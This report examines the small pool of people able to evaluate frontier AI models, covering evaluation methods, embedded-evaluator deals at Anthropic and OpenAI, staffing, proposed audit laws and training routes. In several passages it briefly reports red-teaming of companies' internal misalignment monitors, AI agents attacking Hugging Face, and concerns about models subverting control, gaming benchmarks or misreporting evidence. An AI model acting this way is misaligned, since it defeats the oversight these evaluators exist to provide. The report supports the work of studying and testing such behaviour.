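# The small pool of people able to evaluate frontier AI models, and what follows from it

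## What does evaluating a frontier model take, and who does it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluators design, run or interpret tests of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards stop it from doing. Companies use the results to help decide whether their protections are good enough for release, and governments use them to prepare for new risks. A good result does not certify that a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, judged the science too new for certification in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025. The gravest risks still lacked agreed measurements in September 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), from that month, found no settled way to test whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

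The occupation is only a few years old. METR, a non-profit that tests models from several developers, began inside another research group, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. The AI Security Institute had started building its team a month earlier.

### What evaluators test

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could do something harmful, regardless of who or what initiates it. METR's work on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, is a typical case. Before the release, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping that failures would quickly establish an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried had solved, so the test didn't establish a limit. METR therefore had to use judgement, based on the trend across earlier models and a little extra information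 from Anthropic. It concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Capability tests in other fields are quite different. The AI Security Institute has used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a hidden marker inside a target computer system. It has also run trials comparing people assisted by an AI model to people with only existing tools, such as internet search.

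Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in deception by AI models, is running such tests at OpenAI. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's staff will look for models that subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened while OpenAI used the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. A test that finds no bad behaviour is hard to interpret. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

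Evaluators test a safeguard by attacking it. In October 2026, METR published the results of one such test. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misaligned behaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had successfully done the same at Anthropic in March, also in three weeks.

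Reviews of a company's safety practices involve less testing and more reading. A developer writes down why it believes its models are safe enough, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In an earlier case, the evidence was thin. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomy, so, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which outsiders could not have assessed by running the model.

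Reviews can also cover a whole company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such reviews a regular practice, in which outsiders verify a developer's claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance and places the best current work at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do.

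### Skills and conditions

Much of the daily work is software engineering. A test task needs a realistic setting and a clear definition of success. A model tested as an agent also needs scaffolding, the surrounding program that gives it tools, feeds back results and handles errors. Open-ended questions need a marking scheme. At the AI Security Institute, subject experts wrote the schemes, a language model marked the answers, and human experts' scores were used to calibrate it.

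A model may be able to do far more than it shows on a first attempt, so evaluators try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The AI Security Institute lists methods such as rewording the instructions, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards and building better scaffolding. Too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. But an evaluator who tunes the scaffolding on the same tasks used for scoring will overstate what the model can do, so the institute uses separate tasks for each. Even with these methods, the institute thought it was far from getting as much out of a model as a determined, well-funded attacker could.

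Evaluating a frontier model also takes statistical knowledge. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The analyst's choices therefore produced a wider range than the confidence interval, and somebody had to know enough to try the alternatives.

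Some tests call for specialists in biology or cyber security. Letting a model attempt a real attack is unsafe, so evaluators use stand-in tasks, and an expert has to judge whether success on them indicates a real capability. Deciding which tasks matter can require sensitive information about threat actors and their methods. The AI Security Institute considers access to such information a particular strength of state evaluators. Where the information is classified, evaluators need a security clearance, which rules out many otherwise suitable people.

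The evaluators' employer must also keep developers' secrets, and attackers know it holds them. METR (2026) reported that thieves stole a key to public models in March 2026, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and it treated both episodes as near-misses. Evaluations also need computing power, which the developer often pays for. Time is short as well. The AI Security Institute, working ahead of a company's release date, allowed one to two weeks for a standard round of tests and several weeks for the most thorough kind.

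A newcomer can learn a good part of this from public material. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's framework for writing and running tests, is open source, and anyone can practise elicitation on models already on sale. Outsiders have also contributed tasks, for which METR offered bounties in December 2023. People learn statistics, biology and cyber security in ordinary degrees and jobs. They can get some practice at further training and at reading a model's raw reasoning by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

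Other parts of the job involve things that exist only inside a developer: checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training), the training data, the monitoring systems, and records of what models did when employees used them. An evaluator also has to learn what to ask the staff. In its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The nature of the work suggests that people learn to judge such evidence mainly by working with it, though nobody has measured this. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products, so most outside assessors get little of this experience.

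### Who employs evaluators

Developers employ their own evaluators, who see a model first and have the most access to it. Outside the companies, the best-known groups are small specialist organisations. METR focuses on autonomous work and loss of control, and Apollo Research on deception and subversion. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds tools for examining AI behaviour and runs its own investigations. SecureBio specialises in biological risk. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

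The main government institutes that evaluate frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University researchers work largely on methods and standards. Several from Cambridge, Oxford, Stanford and MIT wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

Professional-services firms entered the field in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years, which the non-profits cannot match. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or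 government money would be better.

Auditors in other fields sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, an organisation checks itself, as when Anthropic tests its own model and writes a risk report. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a direct business interest, traditionally a customer inspecting a supplier. In AI, people also use the term for contractors who help a developer with its own testing. A third-party assessment comes from an outside organisation, whether or not the developer pays it, so the label does little to establish independence. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is close to the line between second-party and third-party assessment. Its findings go first to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

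### The embedding agreements of autumn 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. The case for testing earlier grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. On this view, evaluators need to be inside the company while it trains and uses its models.

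Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" as well.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware and desks. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. This was a real change from the older terms that governed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*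 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was done for METR and published five days after the announcement. Anthropic could have blocked that review altogether, but it made no redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

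| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with the company's risk team | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts |
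| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto; METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Two reports; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce has editorial control, but may publish nothing about internal-only models |
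| Source | 春夏冬; METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Mowshowitz | Transluce |

METR's study of the speed of research at Anthropic shows how much the redaction clause matters. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to late October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to hand over the full text. Its head for the UK and Ireland conceded in her reply of 4 December that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Readers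 therefore get a better-informed opinion than before, but can't see most of the grounds for it.

Gyges objects that METR has no power over Anthropic that the company could not take back. Going by the published terms, this is correct, and the comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. However, METR did use its access to publicly dispute whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. A company can tolerate that kind of disagreement fairly easily, and it is unclear whether the arrangement would survive a finding that put a major release in doubt.

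The complaint about OpenAI is that it gives assessors less access than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

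OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who come in, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take a dispute directly to that committee. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but have not settled its terms.

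## How many people can do this work, and how many are needed?

The agreements of autumn 2026 put six METR staff inside Anthropic and assigned six from Apollo Research to OpenAI. It is hard to say how many more such teams the field could supply, because there is no census of evaluators and they share no job title to count by. Any estimate has to start from the headcounts of particular employers, which include people who don't evaluate models.

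### Headcounts, pay and vacancies

METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Business Insider report. It had about 20 around October 2024, when it advertised for a recruitment manager in METR's *Head of People*. Since then, it has taken on a risk report covering four companies, an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and embedded work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the new staff do other work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists operations and policy people among the recent hires, including a chief operating officer.

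Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that she would like a team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money for it but could not find the people. The jobs open at the time paid up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. He would be glad to see the whole field grow tenfold.

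Other vacancies show similar pay. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a post it was advertising by March 2026, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional candidates. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on a later advertisement, gives a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberforensics specialist. The jobs are different, so these figures don't establish that pay rose during the year. They do make it unlikely that low salaries explain the vacancies, although METR, unlike the companies, has no shares to offer.

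METR gave its donors a more positive account. According to the METR progress report, strong interest from candidates had let it hire excellent researchers, some straight from leading doctoral programmes, and it had moved several of its best infrastructure contractors into permanent jobs. The two accounts are compatible if many people apply and few can do the work. Both accounts also served a purpose, since donors like to hear that hiring is going well and an interview about unfilled posts helps to advertise them. Neither gives the number of vacancies or how long they had stood open, so the evidence shows that a leading employer feels short of people but not how large the shortage is.

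METR's headcount also cannot simply be scaled up to estimate the number of evaluators in the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind the AEF-1 standard, has twelve member organisations. If each were as large as METR, they would employ 420 people, including managers and fundraisers. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, and it leaves out evaluators who work for developers and governments. Adding the full staff of the AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Commission's AI Office would still not give a count of evaluators, because these bodies also employ policy and administrative staff.

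Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, describes the same scarcity from outside METR. He teaches some of the skills that auditors of AI companies will need, and he thinks very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about how a company governs itself. "The AI universe is a very small one," he says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026).

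Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets an even more demanding requirement, but for the team as a whole. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. On this view, even six very able generalists would leave gaps.

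### Who can write the hardest tests?

People who can write tests that still distinguish the best models seem to be the scarcest evaluators. Suppose any frontier model can answer 90 of a test's 100 questions, and one model scores 95 and another 97. The difference comes entirely from the other ten questions, of which the models got five and seven right, and two lucky answers would explain it. Measuring the difference properly requires more questions as hard as those ten. As models improve, fewer people know enough to write such questions and be sure of the answers. The questions can also stop being useful, because developers may train their models on them.

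Cyber security has reached this stage. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, quotes Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network-equipment company Cisco, on a "crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95%, he said, the companies could be training on the test. Cisco had built a new benchmark for its own models because it found no adequate existing one.

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder version of a popular cyber security test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy the vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, the vulnerabilities alone would cost $5 million to $10 million for a test of a hundred items.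 One developer dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet.

Models cannot yet make up for the shortage of evaluators by writing the tests themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its own researchers thought none of them useful. These researchers may be strict judges, but they would also have to use the tests.

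The shortage of test writers matters less for some kinds of evaluation. METR's four-company risk report drew on six benchmarks (four of them METR's own), eight open-ended challenges, and the companies' disclosures about their use of AI agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. An open-ended challenge is easier to set than a hundred difficult questions with known answers, but it takes longer to mark and the marker must be an expert, so part of the work shifts from the test writer to the marker.

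### Are people really the limit?

The testers who spoke to Axios complained mostly about time and access. Some had days to study a model before release, when they used to have weeks. Many shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Larger tests needed more computing power than they could easily afford. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed all of this to the work being voluntary. Companies don't have to let anyone in, so "you have to stay on their good side".

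This diagnosis differs from Barnes's. Ten more evaluators sharing a capped connection for three days would learn little more than the first ten. Where access is the limit, a developer or a legislator could increase the field's output by expanding access, without training anyone.

But better access soon creates a need for people. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved far more material than a normal test before release. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) lists about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a message board that the agents had left behind in about 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team gave most of the reading to AI models. It repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit, and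 it used about $400,000 of credits. At the end, the investigators were still unsure whether the models had reported the evidence truthfully. Somebody had to decide what to look for and which summaries to distrust, and Barnes says she cannot hire people with those skills.

Evaluation is probably held back both by limited time and access and by a shortage of people, but in different kinds of work. Short tests before release suffer most from limited time and access. Embedded evaluation removes much of that obstacle, which makes the shortage of people more apparent.

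### The demand that law creates

So far, most outside evaluation of frontier models has happened because a developer agreed to it. Several US laws and bills would change that. Many of them rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set requirements.

Among the states with a law in place, Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The audit checks whether a company has kept its own promises, which Irwin calls a fairly light requirement. Even so, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objects that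 the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

A Massachusetts bill, the Mass Wins Act, would require much more. In mid-November 2026 it was in conference, where the two legislative chambers settle their differences over a bill. As Irwin describes it, each developer would face an annual audit of whether it follows its safety practices and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, for a total of about four assessments a year. The assessors would see models before release and could question the company.

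The federal FRONTIER AI Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require assessments at a frequency between these. According to Kalkar and colleagues, IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large frontier developers every six months. For the largest developers, the auditors would also have to judge whether a company's practices were good enough, which takes more expertise than checking whether it had followed its own commitments. Irwin thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

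Some measures let organisations qualify as auditors without requiring developers to use them. California's SB 813, for instance, does this for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The White House accord of 29 September, by contrast, commits its signatories to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A developer that couldn't find a frontier specialist could therefore still meet its commitment by hiring an auditor without that expertise.

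Legislators have begun to allow for a shortage. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were working on a federal bill with a transition period, in which the government would do some of the assessments until enough IVOs existed. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. According to 金融界, METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks the field could expand very fast once the industry agrees on norms or governments set clear rules, partly because more employees of AI companies might then move to METR. But Irwin reports that training people may take longer than many supporters of these laws realise.

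### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation gives some idea of the numbers. Suppose that eight developers each undergo three assessments a year, and that each assessment occupies six people for three months. These figures are illustrative, though six is also the size of METR's team at Anthropic. The work comes to

8 developers × 3 assessments × 6 people × 3 months = 432 person-months a year.

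Dividing by twelve gives 36 people working full time. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the starting case | Person-months a year | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 432 | 36 |
| Four developers | 216 | 18 |
| One assessment a year, as in Illinois | 144 | 12 |
| Two assessments a year, as in the FRONTIER AI Act | 288 | 24 |
| Four assessments a year, as in the Massachusetts bill if all four take equal work | 576 | 48 |
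| Two and a half people for eleven weeks | 152 | 13 |
| Twenty people for three months | 1,440 | 120 |
| Evaluators spend only half their time on assessments | 432 | 72 |

Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the answer, so the most uncertain factors matter most. The number of developers might reasonably be four, as in METR's risk report, or eight. The proposed laws differ by a factor of four in how often they require an assessment. The work per assessment varies most. METR's study of the speed of research at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over six person-months, and it covered one question at one company. A team built on Chiodo's principle, with a counterpart for each development role, might need twenty people, although that number is a guess. Over three months they would put in 60 person-months, more than nine times as much.

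Combining the assumptions gives a much wider range. Assessing four developers once a year, with studies the size of METR's, would take about two full-time people. Assessing eight developers four times a year with teams of twenty would take 160, or 320 if evaluators spent half their time on training and research. A legislature that sets only the frequency of audits determines the smaller part of this demand. The rest depends on whoever decides what an adequate assessment contains, and they will be under pressure to require little when evaluators are scarce.

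The starting case would still demand a lot of today's specialists. It would occupy the equivalent of METR's entire staff of 35, including finance and operations, and leave nobody to develop new methods. Gyges argues that METR doesn't have enough staff to check even Anthropic. The six people now at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's summer headcount, and keeping a team that size at each of eight developers all year would take 48 people. But 36 people, or even 320, would be tiny for an ordinary profession, and the number is alarming only if they have to come from a very small group.

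The average number of evaluators needed may be too low for busy periods, because assessments may bunch together, for instance if companies release models at about the same time or share a legal deadline. If all eight assessments were due at once, 48 people would have to be free in the same three months. Even enough evaluators in total may not be sufficient, because they have different skills. A team that lacks a virologist can't fill the gap with a software engineer.

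### Is the pool small, or only narrowly defined?

Many people outside the specialist groups already examine companies, computer systems and AI products for a living. Desai runs Schellman, which assesses cyber security and sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the question. She writes that her profession has spent decades setting standards of competence, independence and quality control in financial reporting, cyber security and privacy. Much of an evaluator's work resembles what members of that profession do now. Reviewing a risk report has much in common with auditing, and attacking a safeguard is much like security testing. METR looked for a specialist in cyberforensics, an occupation established long before frontier models existed.

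Work of this kind on AI has already begun. The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, has joined with AIUC, which certifies AI agents, to combine a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO be anything from an established firm to a single consultant. Accenture's practice with Anthropic could also recruit widely. If the two companies spent a quarter of the $2 billion they have together planned on salaries of $500,000 a year, they could employ 200 people for five years, more than five times METR's staff.

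The main objection to counting all these people is that auditors need a standard to audit against. An accountant checks a company's books against established accounting rules. For the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra argues, companies do not even make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An experienced auditor could establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but it takes research to decide whether those were the right tests or whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

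*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Whether METR would expand into auditing depended partly on finding enough talent to do so without neglecting its first priority, the science of evaluation. This choice is part of the shortage, because the people best able to carry out assessments are often those developing the methods that a larger and less specialised workforce would need.

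The wider pool is also less ready than its size suggests. Thomson Reuters' *Auditing AI transparency* reports that the skills needed to audit AI systems are scarce and uneven among conventional auditors too. Chiodo's 30 audits are evidence of experience with AI companies, but so few companies build frontier models that most of those audits must have been of companies that don't. Desai writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals like her understand governance, controls and evidence. An audit needs both kinds of knowledge, and neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

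A broader definition would add work as well as workers. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine AI products where people use them, not only the underlying models. In their example, the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening might call for independent verification. There are far more such uses than frontier developers. Consultants and accountants who learned to assess AI would have plenty of work in banks and hospitals, and many might never evaluate a frontier model.

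The dispute matters less once the work is divided by task. If three of the six people on each team in the starting case could come from security testing or conventional assurance, the need for frontier specialists would fall from 36 to 18. For the yearly audits that Illinois requires, it would fall to six. Those audits check whether a company has kept its promises, which suits a mixed team well. Specialists would have to do more of the work under the federal bill, which calls for judging whether the largest developers' practices are good enough.

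## Where do evaluators learn the work?

Nobody needs a licence to evaluate a frontier model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for external evaluations, but according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, its AI Office is still working with outside experts to decide which qualifications to require. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can read impressive LinkedIn profiles and still not know whether someone has "ever really done any of this".

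### Developers, doctorates and other professions

A job at a developer gives people direct experience of what outsiders rarely see, such as training runs and monitoring systems. Geoffrey Irving had worked on machine learning for ten years and led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as he explains in *Why I joined AISI*. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. UK AISI's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency*, lists former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among its technical staff. Nobody set this route up as training, so it has no fixed length, intake or selection rate.

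A doctorate in machine learning takes years, and many people add more specific training afterwards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, completed a doctorate in the field and then a fellowship before starting the organisation. METR has hired some researchers straight from doctoral programmes. In its advertisement for evaluations engineers, Apollo requires no formal background and welcomes self-taught candidates.

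Other people bring expertise from another profession. Anthropic says its research fellows have included people from physics, mathematics and cyber security, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists a separate track for AI security. MATS, the largest of the fellowships, added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. A new university programme teaches psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. There are no overall figures for how many people move into evaluation from other professions. The only available count comes from ARENA, a London training programme, where one of the 26 people who finished the latest course had been working in cyber security.

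### Fellowships and courses

MATS now runs three cohorts a year and pairs each fellow with a mentor for a research project lasting 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the programme's largest cohort so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and its host groups included Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. Astra, a similar fellowship of about five months, is based at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and its topics include model evaluations.

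Developers also train people. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on projects that its researchers propose. An OpenAI fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and runs until February, with safety evaluation among its priorities.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a five-week taught course that spends one week on evaluations. The International Programme on AI Evaluation lasts five months and ends with a week in Valencia. Mason-Williams, one of its first 40 fellows, writes in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (2026) that the founders wanted to relieve a shortage of evaluation experts and make the subject an academic discipline. GovAI, a research organisation in London, trains people in AI policy. Its fellowship prepares them better for reviewing a company's safety practices than for testing a model.

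The table gives the latest figures. Coefficient Giving, which appears in four of the five rows, is a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

| Programme | Length | Intake | Share of applicants admitted | Funder | Where graduates went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | About 120 | About 5% | Coefficient Giving | 75% of all alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
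| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | 27 | About 5% | Coefficient Giving | 6 of 26 had jobs in the field, all agreed before the course |
| International Programme on AI Evaluation, 2026 | 5 months | 40 | Under 7% | Coefficient Giving | — |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | — | Anthropic | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
| GovAI seasonal fellowships, 2025 | 3 months | 81 | About 0.5% | Coefficient Giving and others | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles a year later |

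GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 18,000 applications for its 81 places, although the director's foreword gives 74 fellows. ARENA took 29 people in its January and February 2026 course and 26 in its latest, so it trained about 55 in the first half of the year. Adding up the programmes' intakes would overstate the number of new people, because some attend more than one. Eight of the 26 on ARENA's latest course were already working in AI safety or had come from a fellowship.

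All the placement figures come from the programmes themselves, and most cover the whole field of AI safety. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* counts 631 participants since late 2021. If 75% of them now work in the field, that is about 470 people, but they include interpretability researchers, theorists and policy analysts. Nobody has published how many evaluate models. Other programmes report higher rates, but they don't count evaluators separately either. LASR Labs, a London fellowship, reports that 90% of its alumni went into AI safety or security, some of them to the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI's team for dangerous-capability evaluations. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* puts the rate at over 80% for Astra's first cohort, whose employers include METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

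MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Only 123 replied, a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows that MATS had counted by the following winter. In an unsigned analysis of the results, MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. When asked how the fellowship had helped, respondents named research or technical skill (32), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Skill was the most common single answer, but the three answers about credentials and contacts together came up more than twice as often.

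Even an accurate placement rate would not show that a programme had caused the placements. These programmes accept about one applicant in twenty, and those people might have found such work anyway. ARENA reports that its six graduates with confirmed jobs had accepted them before the course began, and that only two others were in hiring processes that came about through the course. MATS could test its effect fairly well by comparing the people it admitted in summer 2026 with the 63 or so it put on the waiting list, who were presumably almost as strong.

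### From application to a first evaluation job

A software engineer with no background in AI safety could apply to ARENA when applications opened on 24 February 2026, take a coding test in March, have an interview in April and start in London on 25 May. The first week covers the basics of neural networks, and the next two cover interpretability and reinforcement learning. In the fourth, participants learn to work out what harm a model might do, generate test questions with a language model, use the AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, and build an agent and its scaffolding. They spend the last week on a project of their own.

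ARENA's participants rated their competence in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. These are self-assessments, and other answers suggest that the evaluations week taught the easier parts of the work. Participants thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, the lowest estimate for any part of the course. Only one of the 26 chose the week as their favourite. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance, which suggests that judging an evaluation is harder to teach than running one.

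She could then apply to MATS by 6 September for the cohort that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. She would learn to do a research project under a mentor, though the project might have little to do with evaluations. Over 80% of fellows win a place on an extension of six to twelve months. She would be looking for a job more than thirteen months after her first application, or, if she took the extension, might not start one until the spring of 2028.

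Employers then test applicants again. METR's *Careers* says the process can include a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and a paid trial of about two days in the office. According to UK AISI's *Careers*, technical candidates face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but some posts require security vetting, which usually calls for at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest clearance. Someone who had come to London for a fellowship would usually not qualify for those posts.

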